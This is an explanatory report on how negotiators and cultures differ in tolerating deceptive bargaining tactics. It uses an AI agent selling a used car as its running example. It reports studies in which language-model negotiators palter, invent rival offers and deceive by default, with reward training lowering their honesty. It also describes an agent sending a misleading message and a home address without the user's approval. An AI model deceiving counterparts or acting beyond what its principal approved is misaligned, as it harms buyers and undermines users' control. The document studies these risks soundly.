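# Cultural and individual variation in what negotiators consider acceptable deception

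## What counts as deception in bargaining, and what it is to permit it

Deception in negotiation means deliberately misleading the other side, whether through a false statement, a true statement chosen for the wrong impression it leaves, or silence. Bargaining creates both opportunity and motive for deception, because each side has information the other wants, especially how much it would concede if pressed, and people are bad at noticing when someone lies to them. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (Cramton and Dees, 1993) notes a common belief that skillful bluffing, exaggeration and posturing help a negotiator succeed. Negotiators disagree about whether such tactics are acceptable. This disagreement becomes a practical problem when someone negotiates on another party's behalf, because they have to know what that party would consider acceptable.

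Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a program that can browse websites and send messages on someone's behalf, to sell a used car and "get the best price, whatever it takes". The car has been in one collision and was repaired, and its brakes will soon need work. The user has told the agent this and said they would accept $7,000 if nobody offers more. The user is the *principal*, the person for whom someone else negotiates. The program is the *agent*, a term that also covers human brokers. The buyer is the *counterpart*. The $7,000 is the user's *bottom line*, the worst terms they would accept, which economists call the reservation price.

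People can already delegate bargaining to an AI agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for a personal AI agent, states that Muse can negotiate for its users and gives selling a car for a higher price as an example.

### Six moves the agent could make

In roughly rising order of seriousness, the agent could do any of the following:

- list the car at $9,500, well above what it expects to get;
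- decline to answer when a buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price;
- reply coolly to a good offer, as if the user hardly cared whether the car sold;
- tell the buyer that someone else has offered $8,800, when nobody has;
- state that the car has never been in an accident;
- promise that the user will replace the brakes before handover, knowing that the user will not.

A high opening price doesn't mislead buyers by itself, since they know asking prices are negotiable, but how the seller describes that price can mislead them. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled with each other over groceries and household goods. One seller, whose reservation price was $1.29, asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price".

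Declining to name the bottom line is *withholding*, which means keeping back information that would help the counterpart, without stating anything false. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, negotiators need not disclose a reservation price but may not lie about it. An agent that never mentions the collision is also withholding, but the buyer has far more to lose in that case.

The cool reply is a *bluff*, a misleading signal about one's own bottom line, eagerness or alternatives. A bluff can be made without words or with them, as in "I can't go below $8,500". The claim about the accident history is a *misrepresentation*, a false statement made to the counterpart about the goods, the facts or one's own position. The offer to replace the brakes is a *false promise*, a commitment that the speaker has no intention of keeping at the time of making it. If a user meant to replace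 the brakes but then ran out of money, the broken promise would not count as a false promise.

These kinds overlap. A bluff is defined by its subject, the negotiator's own position, and a misrepresentation by being a false statement, so falsely saying "I can't go below $8,500" is both.

Research on how people judge deception broadly supports the order of the list. Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer (2018) reviewed that research in *Fifty Shades of Deception* and concluded that people find self-interested lies of omission more permissible than active deception, partly because observers blame the victim for not having asked. People are also more lenient towards faked emotions than towards false information, and towards lies about reservation prices and interests than towards lies about material facts. The review attributes this last difference to *elasticity*, the degree to which a piece of information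 is uncertain and open to interpretation. A bottom line is elastic because the user may say $7,000 on Monday and be glad of $6,800 by Friday, whereas a collision either happened or did not. The list is not a strict ranking, since these are tendencies in people's judgements and the harm done depends on the case.

### Where the kinds run into each other

Suppose the buyer asks about the car's history and the agent answers that it passed its inspection in March without a fault. That is true, but it leads the buyer to conclude that there was no accident. The reply falls between withholding and misrepresentation. Researchers call it *paltering*, the use of truthful statements to mislead. According to Gaspar and colleagues, people judge it more harshly than silence and less harshly than an outright lie. Whether it counts as deception depends on the definition. The 2018 review counts any statement,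 behaviour or omission that intentionally misleads. *Confident and Cunning* (Gaspar and Schweitzer, 2019) uses a narrower definition that also requires the information or emotion conveyed to be false, so the inspection answer does not count as deception.

AI agents often mislead in negotiations without lying outright. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 320 negotiations for each of five language models and scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding without lying, 3 is transparent, and 4 is helpful even against one's own interest. When one party knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own, the informed party averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role, and outright lies were rare. The judge was GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, so the exact scores are less trustworthy than the general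 pattern.

An invented rival offer falls between bluff and misrepresentation. It concerns the seller's alternatives, as a bluff does, but it is also a specific factual claim that a buyer might check. Gaspar and Schweitzer give the example of Ellen O'Hara, a book editor in New York who told a prospective employer that she earned $5,000 more than she did and got a salary $10,000 above her old one. Her current pay was her fallback if the talks failed, but it was also a fact recorded on her payslip. *LLM Rationalis? (2025)* found that some language models also fabricated claims about their alternatives while bargaining, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all.

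Timing can blur the line between withholding information and bluffing. If the agent waits six hours to answer an $8,000 offer that it would gladly take, it has told the buyer nothing false. The delay is still a bluff if the agent waited to make the buyer think the user was indifferent, but not if it waited because the user was asleep.

A seller may also make an empty threat, such as "Commit by tonight or the car goes to a dealer tomorrow", when no dealer is involved. This signals the seller's alternatives in the form of a commitment, so it lies between a bluff and a false promise. Researchers disagree on what to call it. Croson, Boles and Murnighan, in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, reserve "bluffing" for promises and threats that the negotiator will not carry out, and use "misrepresentation" for presenting highly desirable outcomes as the only acceptable ones.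 One practical difference from a false promise is that the buyer loses nothing when the seller does not carry out an empty threat, but does lose something when promised new brakes never appear.

If a car seller says "The garage has it booked in for new brakes on Thursday" and no booking exists, the statement is a misrepresentation. The buyer will also take it as a promise of new brakes, and will probably pay more because of it.

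The case between withholding and false promise arises mostly because the seller is using an agent. Suppose the agent writes that the brakes will be done before collection, expecting the user to agree but not having asked. The agent doesn't know the promise to be untrue, but it is withholding the fact that the user, the only person who could keep the promise, has not yet made it. People selling their own cars speak for themselves, whereas here the agent writes the words, the intention has to come from the user, and the buyer cannot see that the two are separate.

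### Ethical, acceptable, permitted

Suppose the agent is about to invent the $8,800 offer. We can ask whether doing so is ethical, whether this user thinks it is acceptable, and whether this user has permitted it. These questions are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

Whether the tactic is ethical is a question for moral argument, and counting how many negotiators approve of it can't settle that question. Even the mildest spoken lies are still disputed. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining*, started from a clash between theory and practice, since deception about the terms one would settle for is so common that some people treat it as a defining feature of negotiation. Albert Carr had compared business to poker in 1968, with bluffing as part of the game. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* reports that later writers largely rejected Carr's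 ideas, but it still defends lying about reservation prices, which the MIT slides forbid.

Whether this user thinks the tactic is acceptable is a matter of personal attitude. Researchers study such attitudes with questionnaires, most often the Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS) scale. An *endorsement* is a response that rates the tactic as appropriate or as one the respondent would use. Others may disagree with a sincere endorsement. O'Hara called her inflated salary figure a "white lie", while Gaspar and Schweitzer classed it as a self-interested lie.

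*Authorisation* is a principal's decision to let an agent use a tactic. *Consent* is permission a person has actually given for a particular kind of act, which can differ from their general attitude towards it. For example, one user may think invented offers are acceptable but not want any sent from an account in the user's own name to buyers who live nearby. Another may find them distasteful but tell the agent to use them because the rent is due. The buyer hasn't agreed to anything in either case, so the user's permission does not make the lie ethical.

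*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard in Toronto on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was not there and did not know that anyone was coming. He had given Muse general permission to handle the sale but had not approved that message. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on existing authorisation.

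It is also unclear whether the message was deception in the strict sense, which requires an intent to mislead, though this made little difference to the man waiting outside the house. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat words such as "lying" and "honesty" as metaphors when they apply them to language models.

The controls on such agents mainly cover matters other than deception. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a user can limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period, and that Muse needs approval for more sensitive actions. Meta's executives worried that people who must approve every small step would start approving without looking. For the car sale, a user could set all of the available limits, restricting the agent to one listing and one weekend, without telling it whether it may make up a rival offer.

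### What "whatever it takes" leaves open

The phrase can innocently mean that the agent should be patient, answering every enquiry, relisting the car each week and holding out for the buyer who wants that exact model. It can also mean that the user does not care what the agent tells people. Quite possibly the user typed it without thinking about lies.

An AI agent may deceive even when its instructions don't mention deception. *Evolving Deception (2026)* compared bidding agents whose instructions allowed deception with agents whose instructions did not mention it. The agents deceived by default, at rates above 0.84. Explicit permission made their bids more densely deceptive (GPT-5's score on that measure rose from 0.64 to 0.78) but did not win them more contracts. Training for profit can also make an agent less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with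 rewards that depended only on its gains from the deal, its honesty score fell by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. These were simulations, and a commercial agent may have other rules built in, but the results give little reason to assume that an agent with no instruction about honesty will stay honest.

The instruction does not cover deception, and people who give the same instruction differ in what they would allow. An agent that tries to respect the user's wishes therefore has to infer them.

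## How tolerance for deceptive tactics is measured

In questionnaires such as the SINS scale, respondents read a list of tactics and rate how appropriate they find each one. These questionnaires build on a 1983 typology of questionable tactics by Roy Lewicki, a professor of management at Ohio State University. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister (2010), in *Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behavior and Its Consequences*, list its five categories: traditional competitive bargaining, misrepresentation of information, bluffing, questionable ways of collecting information, and interference with the counterpart's professional network. Lewicki used "bluffing" to mean making promises that one will not keep, rather than bluffing about a bottom line. He also placed tactics on a continuum of acceptability instead of sorting them into ethical and unethical, which is why later questionnaires use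 a graded scale for each tactic instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### From a list of tactics to five factors

Lewicki and Robinson (1998), in *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics*, studied how business students viewed such tactics and whether their views fell into groups. According to Ohio State University's press release about the study, *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998), 320 MBA students at Ohio State and 736 at Harvard, all taking a negotiation course, rated 18 tactics from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more appropriate ones.

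Eighteen ratings per student could reflect eighteen unrelated opinions. They could also reflect a single attitude, so that a student who tolerated one tactic tolerated all the others. Researchers use *factor analysis* to find out where between these extremes the answers lie. They start by calculating, for every pair of tactics, how strongly the ratings of one rise and fall with the ratings of the other across respondents. With 18 tactics there are 153 such pairs. Suppose students who accept paying a counterpart's friend for information also tend to accept buying the counterpart expensive dinners for the same purpose, while neither rating is much use for guessing what the student thinks of a high opening price. The two information tactics then probably share an underlying attitude, which statisticians call a factor. The model behind the method treats each rating as a sum:

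rating = average rating of the tactic + (loading 1 × the person's score on factor 1) + (loading 2 × the person's score on factor 2) + … + a remainder

A *loading* measures how closely ratings of a tactic follow a factor. The part of a rating that the factors don't explain is specific to that person and that tactic. The loadings are calculated, but researchers decide how many factors to keep and name each factor based on the tactics that load on it.

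Factor analysis groups tactics that the same people tend to accept. Two tactics with the same low average rating can therefore belong to separate factors if different people accept each one.

Lewicki and Robinson found five clear factors, and these were much alike in the two student samples. Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*, then repeated the exercise with 30 tactics and found five factors again. Pollack, in *How SINS ful Are You?*, a mediator's summary of that paper, describes the respondents as 762 first-year MBA students with an average age of 26.5 and 4.2 years of work experience. Sample items for most of the factors appear in The Trusted Professional's *Study: Americans More Willing to Use Underhanded Negotiation Tactics on Chinese Companies*, and Pollack gives an example for information gathering:

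- *traditional competitive bargaining*, for instance opening with a demand far above what one hopes to settle for;
- *attacking the opponent's network*, for instance trying to get the other negotiator fired so that someone else takes over;
- *misrepresentation*, for instance deliberately misstating information to strengthen one's position;
- *misuse of information*, or inappropriate information gathering, for instance exploiting a relationship to learn how much the other side would pay;
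- *false promises*, for instance offering future rewards for a concession while knowing that they will never come.

The five factors include some tactics that aren't deceptive and leave out some that are. Getting a rival negotiator fired, for example, need not involve a lie. Withholding information has no factor of its own. The 18-tactic questionnaire did include hiding one's bottom line, but none of the five headings covers a seller who stays silent about a collision. Of the six moves open to the agent selling the car, the high asking price, the false accident history and the empty promise of new brakes clearly fit the scale. The invented rival offer fits under misrepresentation, although respondents who mark that item may well have a worse or milder lie in mind.

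Thirty questions are a lot for people who usually have other questionnaires to fill in at the same sitting. Robinson and colleagues found that 16 items were enough to measure the five factors reliably, and these make up the SINS scale. Researchers who shorten a questionnaire normally keep the items that correlate strongly with one factor and hardly at all with the others. A respondent's score on a factor is the average of their ratings for its items.

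A drawback of the shorter form is that its 16 items leave only about three per factor. If a respondent misreads one of three items and marks 5 instead of 2, the score for that factor rises by a full point. That error hardly affects an average over 762 students, but it could matter a good deal to someone estimating what one particular user would allow.

### Which tactics people accept

Tactics range from hard bargaining, which respondents widely accept, to lies and false promises, which they widely reject. The table combines two examples from Lewicki and Robinson's survey with four average ratings that Volkema and colleagues obtained from 33 graduate students in a business negotiation course. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average.

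| Tactic | Average rating (1–7) | Standard deviation | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending not to be in a hurry | 5.94 | 1.39 | Volkema and colleagues |
| Opening demand far above the hoped-for settlement | 5.84 | not reported | Lewicki and Robinson |
| Exaggerated offer | 5.52 | 1.44 | Volkema and colleagues |
| Misrepresenting information | 3.85 | 2.15 | Volkema and colleagues |
| Promise that cannot be kept | 2.15 | 1.37 | Volkema and colleagues |
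| Intentionally misrepresenting facts to support one's position | 1.99 | not reported | Lewicki and Robinson |

The three tactics at the top all belong to traditional competitive bargaining, and respondents rated them well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Volkema and colleagues note that earlier surveys also tended to find this group more acceptable than the other four, which include attacks on a counterpart's network and questionable information gathering. In their own survey, the average falls by about 1.7 points from exaggerated offers to misrepresentation, and by about the same amount again to false promises. The order among the less accepted groups is less certain, since one of the two figures for misrepresentation is almost twice the other. The samples differed, and the wording may have too, which would matter because "intentionally" and "factual" make a tactic sound worse.

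The 33 students disagreed widely about misrepresenting information. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.15, slightly more than the roughly 2 that would result if they had been spread evenly over the seven-point scale. The average of 3.85 therefore combines the views of students who found misrepresentation quite appropriate and others who rejected it outright. They agreed much more about false promises. Tactics with a middling average and a wide spread, as misrepresentation had in this class, are the hardest for an agent to judge on a user's behalf.

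### Two people with the same total

Researchers sometimes add all the ratings into a single total. Volkema and colleagues did so with the 18-tactic questionnaire and got totals from 36 to 99, with an average of 66.82. A total is convenient for statistics, but it hides what an agent would need to know. The scores below, for two invented respondents, Ruth and Owen, on the five SINS factors, show how.

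| Factor | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 7 | 4 |
| Attacking the opponent's network | 1 | 1 |
| Misrepresentation | 1 | 5 |
| Misuse of information | 4 | 2 |
| False promises | 2 | 3 |
| Average of the five | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Ruth loves to haggle. She would readily list the car at $9,500, and she sees little wrong with asking a buyer's cousin what the buyer can afford, but she would be appalled if her agent denied the collision. Owen finds inflated prices a bit silly and snooping distasteful, but he sees a seller's claims about a car as part of bargaining, so a denial would not trouble him much. An agent that had only the figure 3.0 for each of them would have to treat them alike. If it avoided every tactic because 3.0 is below the midpoint, it would not set the high asking price that Ruth wholly approves of. If it took 3.0 as a sign of some tolerance for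 lying and denied the collision, it would wrong her far more seriously.

Respondents also differ in which tactics they accept. According to Pollack, in the data behind the SINS scale, people with negotiating experience scored lower than others on traditional competitive bargaining but higher on false promises. These differences would partly cancel in a single total score, making the experienced group look more typical than it is.

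### Emotional deception and a three-way grouping

The original SINS scale barely covers faked emotions. The closest item is pretending to be in no hurry. In *Lying and Smiling*, Fulmer, Barry and Long (2009) found that people judged emotional deception, such as misrepresenting one's emotional state, more appropriate than informational deception, such as lying about one's needs or preferences. The extended questionnaire, SINS II, adds emotional deception to the five original groups of tactics.

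Without the addition, a researcher would have to guess a person's view of the cool reply in the car sale from their view of opening offers or of lies. Fulmer and colleagues also give a practical reason for measuring the kinds of deception separately. In their study, approval of deception predicted both people's performance in a negotiation exercise and their reputation as negotiators, but the relationships depended on the kind of deception. Robinson and colleagues had found no direct link between endorsing the less ethical tactics and performance. One possible reason for the difference, among many, is that a link that exists for one kind of deception is harder to detect when researchers do not measure that kind separately.

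Another group of researchers divides the tactics into three classes: pretending, deceiving and lying. *Employee attitudes toward questionable negotiation tactics* (Stefanidis, Banai and Richter, 2013) confirmed the division with 233 employees from various industries in Lima, and *Ethically questionable negotiation tactics in the Austrian workplace* (Goelzner, Stefanidis and Banai, 2019) confirmed it in Austria. The classes seem to increase in severity, from pretending, the most socially acceptable, to lying, the least. The respondents were working people outside the United States, an advantage over a scale built from the answers of MBA students at American business schools.

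Someone who accepts lying does not necessarily accept deceiving and pretending, because the three classes are ordered by average severity and individuals may rank them differently. Owen, who minds inflated prices more than lies, would be an exception to the average order. The Peruvian results also suggest that deceiving is closer to lying than to pretending. Stefanidis and colleagues related the three classes to people's broader values. Respondents who scored high on vertical collectivism, meaning loyalty to a group in which rank matters, tended to endorse both deceiving and lying. Those who scored high on horizontal collectivism, meaning solidarity among equals, tended to reject both. Neither value showed that pattern for pretending. Hard bargaining is similarly separate from the other tactics in the five-factor surveys.

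Three classes are easier to handle in research on attitudes and may work better across countries, but they are rather coarse for instructing an agent. A user who would never make a false promise but might be less than truthful about the state of the tyres needs a scale that lists these separately, as the five-factor version does.

### How far the answers can be trusted

Psychologists judge a questionnaire first by its *reliability*, which is how consistently its items measure whatever they measure. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1 and is high when people who rate one tactic above average tend to rate the others above average too. Volkema and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.89 for the 18 tactics, which most researchers would call good.

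Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. With eighteen items, alpha reaches 0.89 when the average correlation between items is only about 0.31. At that correlation, the rating of one tactic accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the rating of another. The total score can therefore be a reliable measure of general tolerance even if someone's view of high opening prices is a weak predictor of their view of false promises.

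Even a reliable questionnaire can mislead an agent about a user, because it may leave out the tactics that matter, and respondents may describe themselves too favorably or rate tactics they know nothing about.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a scale's items cover what the scale is supposed to measure. One gap is the missing factor for withholding. Another is that several items assume a negotiation between organisations. A person selling a used car to a stranger usually cannot get the buyer fired from the negotiation, so a low rating for that tactic gives the agent no useful information. The scale covers the questions that do arise in a car sale, about rival buyers, old damage and how soon the brakes will fail, only in general terms.

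*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Volkema and colleagues' questionnaire stated that there were no right answers, which helps a little. But after a negotiation exercise, their students rated their own honesty at an average of 6.1 out of 7, even though they had used about three questionable tactics each. Students who had used more tactics rated themselves lower, so they had some awareness of what they had done. Even so, people who think this well of their own honesty may understate their tolerance for deception on a questionnaire. An agent relying on their answers would then be too cautious, which would harm buyers less than the opposite error but would still misjudge the user.

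People can rate a tactic from 1 to 7 even when it is unfamiliar to them, for example because they have never bargained through intermediaries or thought about feigning anger over a price. Their rating is then a first reaction to a sentence, but it cannot be distinguished from the same rating given by a dealer who has seen the tactic many times and has a settled opinion about it.

### What people approve of and what they do

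Some questionnaires ask respondents to rate both how appropriate each tactic is and how likely they would be to use it. Both ratings count as endorsement, but they can differ. A shy seller may see nothing wrong with feigning indifference but know that they could never do it convincingly, while another seller may think it wrong to invent a rival offer but admit that they would probably do it if a buyer kept pushing. Volkema and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the two ratings in their student sample, and earlier surveys had also found a high correlation. The researchers considered this close enough to drop the likelihood ratings and analyse only appropriateness.

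This was reasonable for their purpose, but a correlation of 0.70 means that the two measures share about half of their variation, and the other half may matter when software negotiates. Shyness no longer keeps a seller from feigning indifference when an AI agent writes the message. Other reasons for holding back, such as fear of getting caught, remain and may grow stronger. Neither scale captures a decision to delegate, so researchers have built the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory (ANTI), a version of the SINS scale that measures what people would authorise a software agent to do.

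Unlike most researchers, Volkema and colleagues compared ratings with conduct. They paired 66 graduate students from two business courses. One student in each pair represented a telecommunications company looking for premises, and the other represented a property firm. The pairs had two weeks to settle seven points of a lease by email, including the price per square metre and the number of parking spaces. The students representing the telecommunications company had filled in the 18-tactic questionnaire several weeks before the negotiation. Afterwards, three people read the emails and counted four tactics: exaggerated offers, misrepresented information, pretending not to be in a hurry, and promises the writer could not keep.

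At least one side used such a tactic in 31 of the 33 negotiations. Students who gave more tolerant answers on the questionnaire used more of these tactics, with a correlation of 0.49. That is respectable for an attitude measure and is evidence that the questionnaire measures something real, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation in conduct unexplained. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only 33 negotiators, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

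Ratings of particular tactics may be a poor guide to particular lies. The researchers also added up each student's ratings of just the four tactics that they later counted. This sum had a weaker correlation with conduct than the sum of eighteen ratings, even though it covered only the tactics being counted. The correlation was 0.33, which fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The whole explanation may be that a sum of four ratings is noisier than a sum of eighteen, but predicting whether an agent will deny a collision would mean relying on only one or two.

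The students' approval of the tactics was also a poor guide to which ones appeared most often in their emails. They had rated exaggerated offers at 5.52 and misrepresenting information at 3.85, yet those representing the company misrepresented information 25 times and exaggerated offers only ten times. Part of the gap comes from the counting rules. An offer counted as exaggerated only if it lay outside the range in the student's instructions, whereas any factual claim that went beyond the background sheet counted as misrepresentation. One student wrote that the company had grown by 50 percent a year for three years. Someone playing a part may invent such a detail without feeling that they are lying, but would perhaps hesitate to do so about a real company.

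The counterpart's behaviour mattered as well. Volkema and colleagues fitted an equation in which the number of tactics a student used depended on the student's attitude and on an interaction between that attitude and the number of tactics the other side used:

tactics used = 0.060 × attitude + 0.004 × attitude × counterpart's tactics − 1.984

Here attitude is the total of the 18 ratings. For a student with the average total of 66.8, the equation predicts about two tactics against a counterpart who uses none and about 3.4 against a counterpart who uses five. For a student whose total is one standard deviation higher, it predicts about three against a counterpart who uses none. By this estimate, a student of average tolerance uses more tactics against a devious counterpart than a more tolerant student uses against an honest one. Each side was answering the other's emails, so the influence probably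 ran in both directions, and the equation is better evidence that the two sides' conduct was correlated than of who provoked whom.

Evidence on the tactics negotiators actually use remains scarce. *Truth or consequences*, which examined actual use, notes that the vast majority of earlier studies either measured attitudes or intentions by questionnaire or looked only at competitive tactics. It also found that negotiators who faced a few questionable tactics responded with at least as many of their own, but those who faced a large number responded with proportionally fewer.

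Kröcher, Kesting and Smolinski offer one explanation for why the answers negotiators give when calm differ from how they act in a heated negotiation. In their 2026 study, 495 experienced practitioners completed the SINS II scale and a new set of questions about what drives them to use the tactics it lists. The drivers fell into three groups: deliberate weighing of costs and benefits, social norms and pressure, and emotional reactions. The mix of drivers varied by tactic, and the emotional and reactive drivers were meaningfully associated with use. The new questions are still exploratory, and they rely on practitioners' reports of their own motives, which people do not always know.

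If the finding holds, people tell some lies in negotiations out of anger or under pressure, and would not choose in advance to tell them. A user's past bargaining would then overstate how much deception that user wants from an agent. Someone who snapped at a rude buyer and lied that three other people were coming to see the car may have regretted it by the evening, and may not want software to repeat the lie to every buyer.

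## Differences between countries

Average tolerance for deceptive tactics differs between countries, and the size of the difference depends on the tactic. Much of the research compares China with an English-speaking country. In most of these comparisons, Chinese respondents are more tolerant of false promises, misrepresentation and buying information, while the two groups have similar views on hard bargaining.

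### Canada and China, tactic by tactic

Liu, Ma and Liang (2019), in *Personality Effects on the Endorsement of Ethically Questionable Negotiation Strategies*, gave the 16-item SINS scale to 258 people in Canada and 170 in China, all business professionals attending weekend programmes at universities. Respondents imagined negotiating over something very important to them and rated each tactic from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The last column of the table divides the difference between the countries' ratings by the typical standard deviation within a country, because a half-point difference is more meaningful when ratings within each country vary little.

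| Factor | Canada: average (standard deviation) | China: average (standard deviation) | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 2.78 (0.88) | 2.87 (0.85) | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Misrepresentation | 2.11 (0.85) | 2.42 (0.74) | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| False promises | 1.96 (0.91) | 2.40 (0.90) | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 2.41 (1.07) | 2.95 (0.99) | 0.54 | 0.5 |
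| Attacking the opponent's network | 1.82 (0.84) | 2.49 (0.80) | 0.67 | 0.8 |

As a rule of thumb, psychologists call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that standard, the only large gap is for attacks on the other negotiator's standing, which need not involve deception. The gaps for the two plainly deceptive factors, misrepresentation and false promises, are small to medium.

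The samples were not well matched. The Chinese respondents were about five years older on average and included more women. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that older people and women tend to hold stricter standards, so the mismatch probably hid part of the gap. After adjusting for age, gender, education, work experience and personality, Liu and colleagues still found differences between the countries on every factor except traditional bargaining.

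Every average in the table is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so even the higher ratings do not indicate tolerance. The Chinese respondents rated false promises lower than any other tactic. The two groups differed most strikingly in how they ranked the tactics. Canadians found traditional bargaining the most acceptable, as American students had, but the Chinese respondents put information gathering first. This category includes paying friends for information about the other side and cultivating an opponent's friendship with expensive gifts. Liu and colleagues connect the result to *guanxi*, the networks of personal ties that Chinese businesspeople maintain by exchanging gifts and favours. People used to such networks may see a gift as ordinary courtesy even when it also brings in information.

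Scores on the misrepresentation factor also need careful interpretation, because two of its four items describe misleading one's own company, rather than the counterpart, about the nature or progress of the negotiation. A country could score higher because its negotiators are more willing to lie to counterparts or because they are more willing to lie to their own bosses. These are very different for someone who uses an AI agent, because in the second case the agent would be deceiving its user.

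### Other comparisons

Two further surveys by the same circle of researchers had similar results. *Negotiating with the Chinese* (Ma, Liang and Chen, 2013) compared managerial employees in China with Americans and found the Chinese more accepting in four of the five categories, with traditional bargaining again the exception. *Business ethics in Canada, China and Taiwan* (Xiao and Ma, 2015) surveyed more than 600 business students and found that both the mainland Chinese and the Taiwanese considered questionable tactics more appropriate than the Canadians did. Canadian men were more lenient than Canadian women in all five categories, while mainland men and women differed in only one. The gap between Canada and mainland China must therefore have been larger among women than among men in most categories, a difference that cannot be seen from a single figure for each country.

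Zhenzhong Ma took part in all three of these surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be. Rivers and Volkema (2013) provide a more independent check in *East–West Differences in "Tricky" Tactics*. They asked 161 Chinese and 146 Australian participants about 24 tactics in eight categories. Participants imagined selling an expensive turbine system for a company that had missed its targets and would make a loss without the sale. Overall, the Chinese participants found the tactics more appropriate, and they were significantly more accepting of misrepresenting information, making false promises and diverting the other side's attention.

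Emotional deception didn't follow this pattern as neatly. The Chinese participants found it more appropriate to feign positive feelings in some cases, while the results partly supported the prediction that Australians would be more accepting of feigned negative feelings. People in the two countries may therefore differ on whether it is more acceptable for an agent to pretend to be delighted with a buyer or offended by an offer.

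In *A Comparison of Perceptions of Ethical Negotiation Behavior*, Volkema (1998) asked current and future business professionals in Mexico and the United States about 17 tactics. The countries differed in how appropriate respondents found the tactics, and also in the gap between what respondents found appropriate and what they said they were likely to do. This second difference complicates comparisons across studies, because ratings of appropriateness can't simply stand in for ratings of likely use. People in one country may be more likely than people in the other to hold back from tactics they approve of.

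### The nationality of the counterpart

Most of these surveys left the counterpart's nationality open. Cambridge Judge Business School's *More or less ethical* (2015) describes an experiment in which Yu Yang, David De Cremer and Chao Wang varied it, with 389 American and 421 Chinese participants. All were over 22, and the vast majority had jobs and at least some college education. Each imagined being the lead negotiator for a heavy equipment manufacturer, based in Illinois for the Americans and in Hunan for the Chinese. The firm would make a loss unless it sold some expensive excavators. The buyer was either Justin Adams in the United States or Jia Liu in China, so each participant faced either a nearby compatriot or a distant foreigner. Participants rated how likely they were to use each of 16 tactics on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages over all 16.

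| | Buyer is American | Buyer is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American participants | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Chinese participants | 3.92 | 4.06 |

The participants' own country made much more difference than the buyer's. Chinese participants scored more than a point higher than Americans whichever buyer they faced. Changing the buyer's country moved the American average by 0.25 points, which was statistically significant, and the Chinese average by 0.14, which was only marginally significant.

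The gap between the countries was also larger than the one between Canada and China. When the buyers were compatriots, it was 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, or nearly 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The Canadian and Chinese averages differed by about 0.4 points across the 16 items. However, Yang and colleagues asked what people would do when facing a loss, while Liu and colleagues asked what was appropriate.

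American and Chinese participants were both more willing to use questionable tactics on the Chinese buyer than on the American buyer. The Americans differed mainly in their willingness to make false promises and gather information inappropriately. The Chinese participants differed particularly in their willingness to make false promises and attack the opponent's network.

Loyalty to compatriots or distance could explain why the Americans were harsher toward Chinese buyers than American ones, but not why the Chinese were too, though only slightly. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2016), De Cremer's explanation is that negotiators stereotype people from another culture and choose tactics to gain an advantage based on the stereotype. This fits both groups if each expected a Chinese buyer to bargain less scrupulously than an American one. It would also fit the finding from the students'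 lease negotiations that people used more questionable tactics when the other side did.

An older survey gave different results. Elahee, Kirby and Nasif (2002), in *National culture, trust, and perceptions about ethical behavior*, questioned businesspeople in Canada, Mexico and the United States. Mexicans said they were less likely to use questionable tactics with compatriots than with foreigners. Canadians' and Americans' answers did not differ significantly between compatriots and foreigners.

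The American results can be reconciled, because a shift of a quarter of a point is easy to miss and Americans may react to some foreigners and not to others. The Mexican and Chinese results are harder to reconcile. Researchers commonly class both countries as *collectivist*, meaning that people put the group's claims ahead of the individual's, but the Mexicans were more scrupulous with compatriots, while the Chinese were, if anything, more scrupulous with foreigners. How people in a country treat outsiders seems to depend on who the outsiders are.

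### Nationality and country of residence

A person's nationality and country of residence may be associated with different norms. In *Ethically questionable negotiation tactics*, Stefanidis, Banai and colleagues (2021) separated the two by surveying Turks in Turkey and Germany, and Greeks in Greece and Cyprus. They classified tactics as pretending, deceiving or lying.

Turks endorsed pretending, the mildest class of tactics, significantly more than Greeks did when both places of residence were combined. This partly conflicts with the expectation that countries agree about mild tactics and differ only over serious ones. The conflict is only partial because pretending and traditional competitive bargaining are different groupings, and the surveys that found no difference in traditional competitive bargaining covered other countries.

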